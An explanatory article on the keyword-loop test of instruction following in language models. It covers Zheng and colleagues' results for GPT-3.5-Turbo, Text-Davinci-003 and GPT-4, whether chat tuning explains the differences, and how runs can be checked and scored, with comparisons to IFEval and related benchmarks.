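# Keyword-constrained iterative generation as a test of instruction following in chat-tuned language models

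## What is the keyword loop?

The keyword loop tests whether a language model can carry out a short, repeated instruction exactly. The model receives a starting keyword and a number of rounds. In each round, it has to write a sentence containing the current keyword, then pick one word from that sentence as the keyword for the next round. It has to stop after the last round.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced the task, which they called iterative sentence generation with keyword constraint, in the appendix of *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*. The paper is mostly about whether language models can work through textbook algorithms, such as sorting and searching, described in plain English. On the keyword task, GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model that OpenAI built for conversation, passed 58 of 100 cases, while the company's older Text-Davinci-003 passed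 98 and GPT-4 passed all 100.

The whole prompt is three sentences long. The first names the starting keyword. The second describes one round: write a sentence that "MUST include the keyword", select a single word from it "(rather than two or more words)", and print that word. The third sets the number of rounds, anywhere from 5 to 25, and asks for a number in front of each. The capitals and the bracket suggest that the authors had seen, or at least expected, models that left the keyword out or chose a phrase. Written as a program, the task looks like this:

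```
1. keyword = starting word; round = 1
2. write a sentence that contains keyword
3. keyword = one word from that sentence; print it
4. round = round + 1; if rounds remain, go to line 2
5. halt
```

A round is one pass through lines 2 to 4, and a run is the model's whole response to one prompt. Line 2 contains the inclusion rule, which requires the sentence to contain the current keyword. Line 3 contains the selection rule, which requires the next keyword to be a single word from the sentence just written.

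### A run from "art" to "centuries"

Zheng and colleagues print a five-round run by Text-Davinci-003 that starts from "art":

| Round | Keyword | Sentence, shortened | Next keyword | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | art | "Art is a form of expression … mediums" | mediums | last word |
| 2 | mediums | "Mediums such as painting, sculpture, and photography …" | sculpture | middle of a list |
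| 3 | sculpture | "Sculpture is a three-dimensional art form … materials" | materials | last word |
| 4 | materials | "Materials such as clay, metal, and wood …" | wood | end of a list |
| 5 | wood | "Wood carving is a popular form … centuries" | centuries | last word |

The run is correct, since both rules hold in every round and the model stops after the fifth. Every sentence begins with its keyword, and three of the five new keywords are the last word of their sentence. But a writer who always opened with the keyword and chose the last word as the next keyword could satisfy both rules for any number of rounds, without planning ahead or looking back further than the previous line.

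Text-Davinci-003 did not follow that habit strictly, since in rounds 2 and 4 it took an item from a list instead. But its sentences alternate between two templates ("X is a …" and "X such as A, B, and C"), and all five contain either "art" or "sculpture". The last keyword, "centuries", doesn't constrain anything because there is no sixth sentence that has to contain it. A fairly shallow routine could therefore produce a flawless run, so such a run is not strong evidence of planning.

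### How a model writes a run

Jurafsky and Martin's (2026) standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In the book's example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.15 to "your". A procedure then chooses one word, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in to get the next probabilities. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, though most English tokens correspond roughly to words.

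Everything the model has already written therefore becomes input for what it writes next. When round 2 of the "art" run begins, the input consists of the prompt, the first sentence, the line with "mediums" on it and the numeral 2. A sentence about mediums is a very likely continuation. Nothing carries over from one round to the next except this growing text, so printing the keyword both shows a reader which word the model selected and puts that word a few tokens before the sentence that should use it.

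An ordinary program that updates a variable overwrites the old value, but a language model's text keeps all the old values. By the time Text-Davinci-003 started its fifth sentence, the text in front of it held five keywords, and only the latest, "wood", still applied. Jojic and colleagues, in 2023 work that Zheng and colleagues use as a comparison, had a model run algorithms and deleted the working after each pass, keeping only the final state. In the keyword loop, the old text stays, and the model has to follow the most recent keyword.

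The same mechanism explains the numbering. A model that writes "4." at the start of a line can get the next index by adding one to a number already in the text, which is much easier than keeping count without writing it down. Zheng and colleagues also numbered the lines in their algorithm prompts, to help separate the current step from the finished ones.

The model also stops by prediction, producing a special token that marks the end of the text. To finish the "art" run correctly, it has to make that token likely after "centuries" and unlikely after "wood", although the text looks almost the same at both points, with a sentence followed by a keyword. The two points differ in the numeral on the line, and the number of rounds is given in the prompt, which by then is some way back. For their bracket-matching algorithm task, Zheng and colleagues made the word "halt" cut off the output, because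 GPT-3.5 in particular tended to continue after finding the error. The keyword-loop prompt contains no such word.

The loop therefore requires a model to keep track of one changing word, obey the two rules, count, and stop. None of these is hard for a single round. Zheng and colleagues ran all their models at a temperature of 0, at which a model in effect always produces its most probable token. Jurafsky and Martin note that text written this way tends to be generic and repetitive, which may partly explain why the "art" sentences are so similar.

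### What instruction tuning and chat tuning add

A model that can predict the next word won't necessarily do what a request asks. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, give two examples from early work with GPT models. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request: "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." When asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it wrote that the small dog crossed the road. A base model might similarly respond to the keyword-loop prompt with a second prompt that starts from "music".

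The usual remedy is instruction tuning, in which developers continue the same next-token training on a collection of instructions paired with suitable responses. These collections are large and varied (one has 12 million examples from 1,600 tasks) because developers want the model to follow instructions in general, including those for tasks that were not in its training data. The keyword loop is a fair example of such a task, since Zheng and colleagues invented it for their paper. A model that succeeds is probably working out the loop from the wording of the prompt, without having learned it in training.

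A further stage, preference alignment, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and trains the model towards the one that someone has marked as better. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the people who do the marking need only an opinion about the end result. That is convenient for most purposes but rather imprecise for something like the keyword loop, where a person comparing two runs of 25 rounds would have to check fifty details in each run to notice every mistake.

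Chat tuning means training an instruction-tuned model further for conversation with a user. It isn't sharply distinct from instruction tuning, since Jurafsky and Martin treat examples of how to carry on a conversation as ordinary instruction-tuning data. Of the models tested, Text-Davinci-003 is instruction-tuned and GPT-3.5-Turbo is chat-tuned.

### Why a word game appears in a paper about programs

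Zheng and colleagues' interest in this comes from a 1966 theorem by Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini, who showed that three ways of arranging steps are enough to build any program. Sequence is doing one step and then another. Selection is doing one of two things depending on a condition, as in "if it rains, take the bus, otherwise walk". Iteration is repeating a step for as long as a condition holds. The lecture note *Complete set of control statements* defines "enough" precisely to mean that every program someone can write in the language has an equivalent that uses only these three and behaves the same way on the same input.

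Zheng and colleagues apply this to language models. They reason that a model that cannot reliably manage one of the three will fail at running programs in general, while one that manages them all could in theory carry out any computation that fits into its context, the amount of text it can take in at once. They illustrate this with the "art" run at the start of the paper, since repeating a step, updating a value and stopping on a count closely resemble what a computer does when it executes a program.

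The keyword loop uses sequence and iteration but hardly any selection, which in Böhm and Jacopini's sense means branching on a condition. Picking a word from a sentence doesn't count as selection, because the model does the same thing in every round whatever the sentence is. The only condition is the check on whether rounds remain. The bracket-matching task does require branching, because the model has to store a bracket if it opens, look for its partner if it closes, and declare the whole string invalid if the two don't match.

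The lack of branches matters less in theory, because Böhm and Jacopini's paper also contains a proof that loops can replace them. But the replacement requires extra variables, and the keyword loop has only the keyword and the round number. It is also a single loop with no others nested inside it. Success therefore shows that a model can handle two of the three structures in nearly their simplest form, not that it can run arbitrary programs.

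One advantage of the test as a probe of control flow is that it is short. Zheng and colleagues attribute some of the GPT-3.5 models' failures on graph algorithms to a context of about 4,000 tokens, which was too small for all the working. The five sentences of the "art" run total 67 words. At that rate, 25 rounds would take a few hundred words, including keywords, so the context limit would not explain a model's failure on the keyword loop.

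### A task that writes its own next instruction

In the keyword loop, the requirement for round 3 does not exist until the model has finished round 2. If Text-Davinci-003 had printed "ceramics" after its second sentence, which does not contain that word, it would have broken the selection rule and changed the subject of everything that followed. The prompt could instead have listed the keywords in advance, asking for five sentences containing "art", "mediums", "sculpture", "materials" and "wood", in that order. The model could have produced the same sentences, but every requirement would have been in the prompt from the start, and a slip in the second sentence would not have changed what the third had to contain.

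The model can also make its own task easier or harder through its choice of keyword. It had twelve words to choose from in its second sentence, and the prompt allows any of them, so "such" would have been as valid as "sculpture". A concrete noun makes the next sentence easier to start, and the model chose a noun every time in the printed run.

The keyword loop fixes the order of the steps but not their content, so countless different runs are correct. An ordinary algorithm leaves no such freedom. In Zheng and colleagues' binary search example, GPT-4 looks for the number 18 in a sorted list of nine numbers by repeatedly halving the range left to search. It checks positions 4, 6, 7 and 8, and finds the number at position 8. The instructions fix each of those positions, and Zheng and colleagues could mark an algorithm run by comparing its last line with the known answer. They included the keyword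 loop to show that program-like prompts can do more than run programs. "Generate a sentence" is a step that is easy to request in English but hard to express in a traditional programming language.

People use similar prompts for practical work. *From Sparse to Dense* (Adams, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) describes chain of density, a way of summarising news articles in which a single prompt has GPT-4 repeat two steps five times. The model first finds one to three entities (names and other specific details) that are in the article but missing from its previous summary. It then rewrites the summary at the same length to include them, without dropping any that were already there. In both this method and the keyword loop, what the model must do next depends on what it has just written, but only this method gives the model a text to draw new material from.

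The prompt worked on average. Over 100 articles, the number of entities per summary rose from 6.4 in the first version to 12.1 in the fifth, while the length stayed between 67 and 72 tokens. But not every run followed the rules. In the example that Adams and colleagues print, about a collision at the Chinese Grand Prix, the third summary mentions Nico Rosberg's Mercedes. The fourth keeps Rosberg but drops the Mercedes, although the prompt forbids dropping entities. The study measured the density of the summaries and readers' preferences among them, neither of which shows how many runs kept every rule in every round.

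## What did the first experiment find, and is chat tuning to blame?

Zheng and colleagues built their test by pairing each of 20 starting words with each of five run lengths: 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 rounds. That makes 100 cases, or 1,500 rounds if a model finishes every run. The words are mostly everyday topics such as "art", "business", "medicine" and "traffic".

The experiment tested three OpenAI models: gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, text-davinci-003 and gpt-4-0314. The digits at the end of the two chat models' names are dates in March 2023 and identify snapshots that later updates do not change. Each model ran once on each case, at a temperature of 0.

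| Model | Cases passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58 of 100 | 48 to 67% |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 98 of 100 | 93 to 99% |
| GPT-4 | 100 of 100 | 96 to 100% |

Zheng and colleagues give only the scores. The intervals come from Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, and show roughly how much each score might change with a different hundred cases of the same kind. The two-case gap between Text-Davinci-003 and GPT-4 could easily be chance, but the 40-case gap between those two and the next-highest score is too large to be.

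The formula assumes that the cases are independent, which is doubtful here. The prompts for 5 and 25 rounds starting from "art" differ only in a number, so a model at temperature 0 may well begin both runs with the same sentences and make the same mistake. In the worst case, there are effectively only 20 observations, one per starting word. The intervals would then be about 37 to 77% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 81 to 100% for Text-Davinci-003, which still don't overlap.

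Although each case was attempted only once, bad luck in sampling doesn't explain GPT-3.5-Turbo's 42 failures, because a temperature of 0 leaves almost no room for it. Repeated runs do still vary a little. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put opinion-poll questions twice to the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.1, and 2.8% of its answers changed, compared with 7.0% for the June version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls these figures the closest published counterpart to its own check of a model against itself. A keyword run has far more places to diverge than a multiple-choice answer, so a second attempt might change the score of 58 by several cases, but it is very unlikely to change it by 40.

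### What the scores leave open

Zheng and colleagues report the keyword-loop results in two sentences and a three-row table. They don't break the scores down by length, include an example of a failed run, or explain how they decided whether a run passed.

The breakdown by length matters most, because a score of 58% fits two different patterns of failure. There were 20 runs at each length, so the 42 failures could include every run of 20 and 25 rounds and only two shorter ones. In that case, GPT-3.5-Turbo would handle the loop well until it gets long. Or there could be about eight failures at every length. Then 5 rounds would be as risky as 25, and the more likely cause would be a misreading of the prompt from the start.

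Without a failed run to look at, readers also can't tell whether GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped keywords, chose phrases, stopped early or did something else. The scoring might also have caused some of the failures. The prompt doesn't say how to label the new keyword, but Text-Davinci-003 wrote "Keyword:" in front of each one. If a script looked for that label, it would have failed a correct run that was laid out differently. This is speculation, but the problem would affect chat models more than most, since they tend to add extra words. The paper links to a public repository for its code and data. If the repository includes saved outputs, they would settle these questions.

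### The same models on other tasks

The paper's main results help to show whether GPT-3.5-Turbo was a poor executor in general.

| Task | Cases | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Text-Davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword loop | 100 | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| Bracket matching | 1,000 | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Longest common subsequence | 100 | 38% | 71% | 100% |
| 26 textbook algorithms | 260 | 35.0% | 36.2% | 100% |
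| 4 numerical algorithms | 40 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In bracket matching, with strings of up to 20 brackets, GPT-3.5-Turbo got only 66% of the answers right, compared with 50% for guessing, while Text-Davinci-003 got all 1,000 cases right. In the longest common subsequence task, the model has to find how many letters two short strings share in the same order, which requires a nested loop. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below the 44% that Zheng and colleagues report for random guessing on this task.

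The gap almost disappears on the 26 textbook algorithms. Text-Davinci-003's score is 36.9% in the text but 36.2% in the table, and the individual scores in the table average 33.8% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 35.0% for Text-Davinci-003. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion, since those averages amount to 88 and 91 correct answers out of 260.

That near-tie is less informative than it looks, because the two models' scores differed greatly on some algorithms. On Floyd-Warshall, which finds the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, GPT-3.5-Turbo got none of ten cases right and Text-Davinci-003 got all ten. On heapsort, GPT-3.5-Turbo led by 90% to 20%. It was ahead on nine algorithms and behind on ten, and would have had the higher average without Floyd-Warshall. Five of the seven ties were at zero, so they don't show which model is better at following steps.

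The keyword loop and bracket matching arguably belong together, because both need almost no arithmetic and so come closer to measuring only how well a model follows a procedure. Zheng and colleagues attribute many of the two older models' errors on the textbook algorithms to miscalculation, which might have hidden a difference in how well models follow the steps.

GPT-3.5-Turbo did better on minimum search, though, which is one of the simplest loops because it takes a single pass through a list. It scored 90%, and Text-Davinci-003 scored 60%. With ten cases each, the difference could be chance, but it doesn't fit the idea that GPT-3.5-Turbo was bad at simple loops in general.

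The ranking also depended on how the prompt described the steps. Zheng and colleagues repeated the algorithm tests with Python code instead of English instructions. On bubble sort, GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 60% to 100%, while Text-Davinci-003 fell from 70% to 0%. The keyword loop had only one wording, so nobody knows whether another wording would have narrowed the gap or even reversed it.

Zheng and colleagues also scored the intermediate states for five of the algorithms. Their measure, process accuracy, is the share of those states that a model gets right before its first mistake, averaged over ten runs.

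| Algorithm | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Text-Davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 71.7% | 81.4% |
| Knuth-Morris-Pratt (text search) | 86.7% | 66.7% |
| Task scheduling | 71.0% | 50.0% |
| Optimal binary search tree | 43.2% | 4.4% |
| Breadth-first search | 18.7% | 0.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo leads on four of the five. In task scheduling, Text-Davinci-003 completed five runs perfectly and got nothing right in the other five, while GPT-3.5-Turbo completed four and got about halfway through the rest before making an error. This suggests that GPT-3.5-Turbo is not generally weak at carrying out steps. But a model that gets most of the way before making an error would do badly on any test that fails a run for one error, and the keyword loop may be such a test.

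### How closely related are the two older models?

The results suggest that chat tuning, which GPT-3.5-Turbo had and Text-Davinci-003 did not, may make a model less literal. Good conversational replies often vary, explain things and stop when the other person has had enough, and these habits could plausibly interfere when a model has to repeat the same two steps 25 times. OpenAI's July 2023 announcement *GPT-4 API general availability* listed the "chattiness" of its chat models' responses among the gaps the company was still working to close.

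For the comparison to support this explanation, the two models should differ in little besides their tuning. They were related. Microsoft Learn's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, a support answer that draws on OpenAI's model index, traces text-davinci-003 through text-davinci-002 to a base model called code-davinci-002. It also says that OpenAI fine-tuned ChatGPT from a model in that GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI described gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 as an improvement on text-davinci-003, optimised for chat, but "improvement" could mean further training of the same network or a new network.

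GPT-3.5-Turbo's price gives some reason to suspect that it was a new network. The Decoder (2023) reported at the launch that it cost $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, a tenth of what OpenAI charged for its existing GPT-3.5 models. A much smaller network would explain the lower price and might also explain the errors. But OpenAI credited "system-wide optimizations" with cutting ChatGPT's costs by 90% since December, which could include cheaper ways to run a network of the same size. The algorithm scores are also some evidence against GPT-3.5-Turbo being simply a weaker model, since a weaker model should have fallen behind on those too.

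The two models also received their prompts differently. Text-Davinci-003 used an interface that continues free text, whereas the chat interface divides text into messages. Zheng and colleagues wrote the first line of the working into their algorithm prompts so that the model would start executing the algorithm instead of paraphrasing it. A text-continuing model can go straight on to line 2, but a chat model receives line 1 as part of a user's message and has to begin a new reply. This may have hurt GPT-3.5-Turbo in bracket matching. It is a weaker explanation for the keyword loop, because the printed prompt for that task contains no first line. GPT-4 also coped with the chat interface in both tasks.

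GPT-4 is the usual counterexample to the chat-tuning explanation. OpenAI optimised it for chat as well, and it made no errors on the keyword loop, so chat tuning doesn't necessarily ruin a model's ability to follow instructions literally. Chat tuning could still reduce reliability. GPT-4 was a far more capable model, and if tuning had made it slightly less reliable, a test this easy might not have shown it.

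### Literal compliance within chat models

Chen and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared chat models with other chat models. They gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Judging by the dates, the March versions are the same snapshots that Zheng and colleagues used.

One of Chen and colleagues' tests gave the models 50 easy programming problems and asked for code and nothing else. A program counted only if it ran and passed the tests exactly as the model had written it. The March version of GPT-3.5 passed 22%. After Chen and colleagues removed the text around the code, it passed 46%, so extra text had spoiled 12 of its 23 working programs. The March version of GPT-4 passed 52% both before and after, because it had added nothing that needed removing. As in the keyword loop, both models were chat-tuned, but only one did literally what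 the prompt asked.

The March GPT-3.5 also had trouble with the order of steps. Chen and colleagues asked it whether numbers were prime and told it to think step by step before answering. For 17077 it wrote "No", then worked through the steps correctly and concluded that the number was prime. Over 1,000 numbers it scored 49.6% with the step-by-step instruction and 50.5% without it, so the instruction did not improve its accuracy. A comparable mistake in the keyword loop would be to give the next keyword before writing the sentence it should come from. It is unknown whether GPT-3.5-Turbo ever did that, but a model that answers before working through the steps is poorly suited to a task that consists entirely of following a procedure.

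By June, GPT-3.5 had switched to reasoning before it answered, and it scored 76.2% on the primes. GPT-4's score fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4 because it had mostly stopped writing out the steps. When asked to answer yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 complied in 99.5% of cases in March and 0.5% in June.

That last figure needs some care because, in the example that Chen and colleagues print, the June version did put its answer in brackets, but with a capital letter, and their scoring counted this as a failure. Most users would consider the difference trivial, though it could cause problems for a program that reads the output. Other changes are harder to dismiss. Compliance with an instruction to avoid apologising fell from 74% to 19%. When asked to describe machine learning with words ending in "n", the March version did so, but the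 June version wrote something sensible on the subject and ignored the required ending. Like the inclusion rule, that instruction constrains individual words.

When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 three formatting instructions one at a time, such as adding a comma to each word, its compliance changed by no more than four points between March and June. When they combined the comma instruction with one to remove quotation marks, compliance fell by 24 points over the same period. The keyword loop also combines instructions, so a model could follow each one well on its own and still fail the loop.

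Both GPT-4 versions were chat models, yet OpenAI's changes between March and June moved literal compliance by tens of points. "Chat-tuned" is therefore too broad a label to predict how a model will do on the keyword loop, and the particular version matters a great deal. The March GPT-4 also did not follow instructions well on every task. In a question-answering program that expected replies in a fixed format, it got only 1.2% of answers exactly right, compared with 37.8% for the June version. Chen and colleagues trace at least some of the March failures to replies that the program could not parse.

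None of this rules out chat tuning as a cause. Chen and colleagues tested no model without it, so they could not measure how much it weakens instruction following on average, and OpenAI did not disclose what the updates contained. Together, the two studies support only the conclusion that the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo followed literal instructions unusually loosely. Its conversational training may well be the reason, but a smaller network or some peculiarity of that version could also explain the scores.

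More recent work shows that chat models can still do less than a prompt asks. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) asked GPT-4o for a 1,000-word analysis and got 326 words. With an added instruction to be as thorough as possible, and a higher temperature, the same model wrote 988, so it could write about as much as requested but did not by default. It also gave only five items when asked for a list of eight. A similar default could end a 25-round keyword run early. But Ma and Liu used only three prompts for this experiment and did not compare kinds of tuning, so their results can't show what causes this behavior.

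### A comparison that would isolate the cause

Rerunning the original comparison is no longer straightforward, because OpenAI scheduled text-davinci-003 for retirement on 4 January 2024. The company named gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as its replacement and described it as "trained similarly to text-davinci-003". Testing that model against gpt-3.5-turbo on the 100 cases would be a simple first step. If the instruct model passed nearly all of them and the chat model again passed about 58, the chat-tuning explanation would be considerably more plausible. It would still be unproven, because OpenAI did not say in its announcement that the two share a base model, although their names suggest it.

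A proper experiment needs one base model with known weights and at least three tuned copies. Researchers would train the first copy on instructions and responses only, the second on the same material followed by conversations, and the third on the same material followed by further instructions, so that the second and third get equal amounts of training. If conversation is the problem, only the second copy should do badly on the keyword loop. If any additional training makes a model less literal, the second and third should both do worse than the first.

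Preference training has to stay the same across the copies or vary separately. OpenAI used reinforcement learning for text-davinci-003 too, so that stage alone can't distinguish it from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each copy should also receive the prompt both as plain text and as a chat message, to separate the effect of training from that of the interface.

A hundred cases would be plenty to detect another gap of 40 points. Distinguishing a model that passes 95% from one that passes 90% would take more than 400 independent cases per model, at the usual standards of significance and power. Those cases should come from new starting words, not from testing the same 20 words at more lengths. The results for each length should be published along with the failed runs.

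## How can a run be scored without an answer key?

A keyword run can be correct in countless ways, so a checker can't compare it with a stored answer. It has to test whether each line has the required relation to the line before it.

Zheng and colleagues give three reasons for mostly not marking their algorithm runs this way. A checker would need a second machine to compute each step, hand-written patterns have trouble extracting intermediate results from free-form English, and GPT-4's runs alone came to 260 cases of up to 100 lines each. They argue that a model that gets every final answer right has very probably got the steps right too. That argument doesn't apply to the keyword loop, which has no final answer, but the loop's steps are much easier to check because each requires comparing only a few words.

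### Six checks

A program first has to split the run into rounds, and each round into a sentence and a new keyword. It can then check the following, in order:

1. The sentence contains the current keyword, which in round 1 is the starting word from the prompt.
2. The new keyword is a single word.
3. The new keyword occurs in the sentence just written.
4. The next round uses that keyword and not some other word.
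5. The rounds carry the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with no gaps or repeats.
6. The run ends after the required number of rounds.

Check 1 tests the inclusion rule, and checks 2 and 3 together test the selection rule. Check 4 is often redundant. In the "art" run, the model printed only the new keyword, so testing whether the next round uses it is the same as applying check 1 to that round. But some models might restate the keyword at the top of each round. Such a model could select "river", open the next round with "Keyword: water", and write a good sentence about water. Only comparing the two rounds would reveal the switch.

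### What counts as the same word?

The prompt leaves open several questions about how to apply these checks. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) faced similar questions when they built IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, they warn that very few instructions are completely checkable, because there are always edge cases.

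Capitalization is the easiest question to settle, because the check should simply ignore it. Every sentence in the "art" run begins with its keyword, so the keyword is capitalized there but not in the prompt or on the line where the model printed it. A case-sensitive check would fail all five rounds of a flawless run.

Inflected forms of the keyword and longer words that contain it are harder to score. The strictest rule accepts only the exact word. A looser rule also accepts inflected forms, such as plurals and past tenses. The easiest rule to program is a substring check, which looks for the keyword's letters anywhere in the sentence, including inside longer words.

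| Keyword | Word in the sentence | Whole word | Inflected forms | Substring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| window | windows | reject | accept | accept |
| city | cities | reject | accept | reject |
| work | workers | reject | reject | accept |
| fall | snowfall | reject | reject | accept |
| art | party | reject | reject | accept |

The substring check rejects "cities" for the keyword "city", so it is not strictly the most lenient of the three. Its worst fault is that it accepts "party" for the keyword "art", which no reader would do.

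Existing benchmarks differ on which forms of a keyword count. The forbidden-word check in Google Research's published IFEval code ignores capitals but matches only whole words, so "transformer" does not count as a use of "transform". Chen and Wan (2023), in *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models*, accept any reasonable inflection of a required keyword. The "workers" and "snowfall" examples come from their list of awkward cases, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 put a keyword inside a longer word.

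The choice of check affects the original test, because 5 of its 100 cases use "politic" as a starting word. "Politic" is a rare adjective meaning prudent, and a model given it may write about politics instead. A whole-word check rejects "politics", while a substring check accepts it. A check for inflected forms might accept or reject it, depending on its dictionary, because "politics" isn't really the plural of "politic".

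In the published scores, GPT-4 passed all five of these cases, and Text-Davinci-003 must have passed at least three, since it failed only two cases in total. Either both models used "politic" as a word in its own right, as in "the body politic", or the scoring accepted "politics". The second seems more likely, but Zheng and colleagues don't give their scoring rule. Strict scoring of this word could explain at most 5 of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 42 failures.

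The whole-word check that ignores capitals is probably the best default for a test of literal instruction following, because the prompt asks for the keyword itself, not a related word. A second score that accepts inflections would show how much the results depend on this choice. Replacing the keyword "politic" with "politics" would remove the problem.

Hyphens raise the same question for the selection rule. The third sentence of the "art" run contains "three-dimensional". A checker that splits words at hyphens would count that selection as two words, while one that doesn't would not find "dimensional" in the sentence. Accepting either selection is reasonable because the prompt doesn't define a word. Compounds written without a hyphen don't need this leniency, since a sentence with "court" and "house" in separate places does not contain "courthouse". Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in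 *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* that GPT-4 split 42% of compound keywords.

Some keywords are valid but defeat the purpose of the test. The prompt doesn't forbid choosing "the" or reusing a keyword. A model could write "Art is long", select "art", and repeat both lines 25 times without breaking a rule. Failing such a run would enforce a requirement that isn't in the prompt. It is fairer to pass it and report separately how many different keywords the model used and how many were words like "the" and "of".

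The last two checks should also tolerate differences in layout, such as "Round 1:" in place of "1.", and a polite closing line after the last round. A sixth numbered sentence in a five-round run is an extra round and should count as an error.

### From checks to a score

Once the checker has a verdict on every round, there are several ways to combine them. Three measures suit the keyword loop directly:

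```
run accuracy   = runs with no error and the right number of rounds / all runs
round accuracy = rounds that obey both rules / max(rounds produced, rounds required)
prefix score   = correct rounds before the first error / max(rounds produced, rounds required)
```

The second and third formulas give a score for one run, which the tester averages over all runs. Dividing by the longer of the two lengths penalises a run both for stopping early and for going on too long. A model that writes five correct rounds and then an unwanted sixth scores 5/6, or 83%.

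The prefix score applies Zheng and colleagues' process accuracy, which they used only for algorithms, to the rounds of the keyword loop. They ignore everything after the first error because later results depend on the wrong one. This reasoning fits a sorting algorithm better than the keyword loop, where a model that selects an invalid keyword in round 3 can still follow both rules in round 4. In a 25-round run whose only error is in round 3, the round accuracy is 96% and the prefix score is 8%. The prefix score still shows how far a model gets before its first error.

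The 58, 98 and 100 in the original table are presumably run accuracies, because they are whole numbers out of 100 cases. An average over rounds would probably have produced decimals, which appear elsewhere in the paper.

Researchers who study keyword tasks use two measures. Li and colleagues define the instance success rate as the share of texts that contain every required keyword, and the keyword coverage rate as the share of required keywords that a text contains. The two rates can differ widely. In Chen and Wan's main test, with about four keywords per sentence, the small open model Falcon-7B-Instruct covered 87% of the keywords but included all of them in only 55% of its sentences. For GPT-4, the figures were 99% and 97%.

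IFEval similarly distinguishes between the share of instructions that a model follows and the share of prompts in which it follows every one. It also scores each response with a strict check, which uses the response as it stands, and a loose check. The loose check removes the asterisks, the first line or the last line, in every combination. Including the original, this gives eight versions, and the response passes if any of them does. For example, if a response must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the asterisks can spoil an exact match in the strict check, but the loose check removes them.

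| IFEval score, 2023 | Every instruction in the prompt | Single instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, strict | 76.9% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4, loose | 79.3% | 85.4% |
| PaLM 2 S, strict | 43.1% | 55.8% |
| PaLM 2 S, loose | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the loose check can pass responses that should fail. This could easily happen in the keyword loop. If the task asks for five rounds and a model writes six, each on one line, removing the last line makes the run look correct. A safer version would remove only the formatting marks and any unnumbered text before the first round or after the last.

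These IFEval scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.9% for GPT-5. It also applies a measure called reliable@10, which passes a model on a test case only if it succeeds on all ten similar prompts that differ in wording or detail. On this measure, GPT-5's score falls by 18.3%, to about 78%, and a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo loses more than half of its score. Testing the keyword loop in ten wordings would similarly show how much its scores depend on the original prompt.

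### One run, many scores

Suppose a model receives the starting word "music", is asked for five rounds, and produces this invented run:

| Round | Sentence | New keyword | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Music drifted through the open window. | window | none |
| 2 | Both windows faced a quiet river. | river | "windows" for "window" |
| 3 | The river froze during the long winter. | long winter | two words |
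| 4 | After a long winter, the boats returned. | boats | none |
| 5 | (missing) | (missing) | no round |

Round 4's keyword, "long winter", results from the error in round 3, but the round 4 sentence does contain it. The scores below are based on the keyword that the model actually printed in each round, so round 4 is correct and the error in round 3 counts only once. For the IFEval measure, the prompt counts as five instructions: include the keyword, choose a single word, take it from the sentence, number the rounds, and write five rounds.

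| Measure | Whole words only | Inflected forms accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Run accuracy | 0% | 0% |
| Prefix score | 20% | 40% |
| Round accuracy | 40% | 60% |
| Instructions followed, as in IFEval | 40% | 60% |
| Keyword coverage, each keyword in its own sentence | 60% | 80% |
| Keyword coverage, anywhere in the run | 100% | 100% |

The same text scores anywhere from 0 to 100%. IFEval's whole-prompt score is also 0 on both the strict and the loose check, because the loose check only removes lines, which can't supply a missing round.

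The 100% in the last row comes from applying a keyword measure without adapting it. Every new keyword comes from a sentence in the run, so a search of the whole text will always find it, and the run would also pass on instance success rate. The measure becomes meaningful only when the checker looks for each keyword in the sentence that was supposed to use it. Even then, it does not check the selection rule, so "long winter" does not lower the score.

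Round accuracy also depends on the denominator. Dividing by the four rounds the model wrote, instead of the five requested, would raise it to 50% or 75%. A model could then improve its average by stopping before it made a mistake. Run accuracy is the clearest headline figure because the task is to carry out the whole loop, but it should appear alongside round accuracy and the position of the first error.

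### How often are program checks wrong?

Programs that check responses to other tasks err mostly by rejecting correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers used in training language models, cites a rule-based mathematics checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. It also describes an audit in which two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of a set of rewritten answers, all equivalent to the original.

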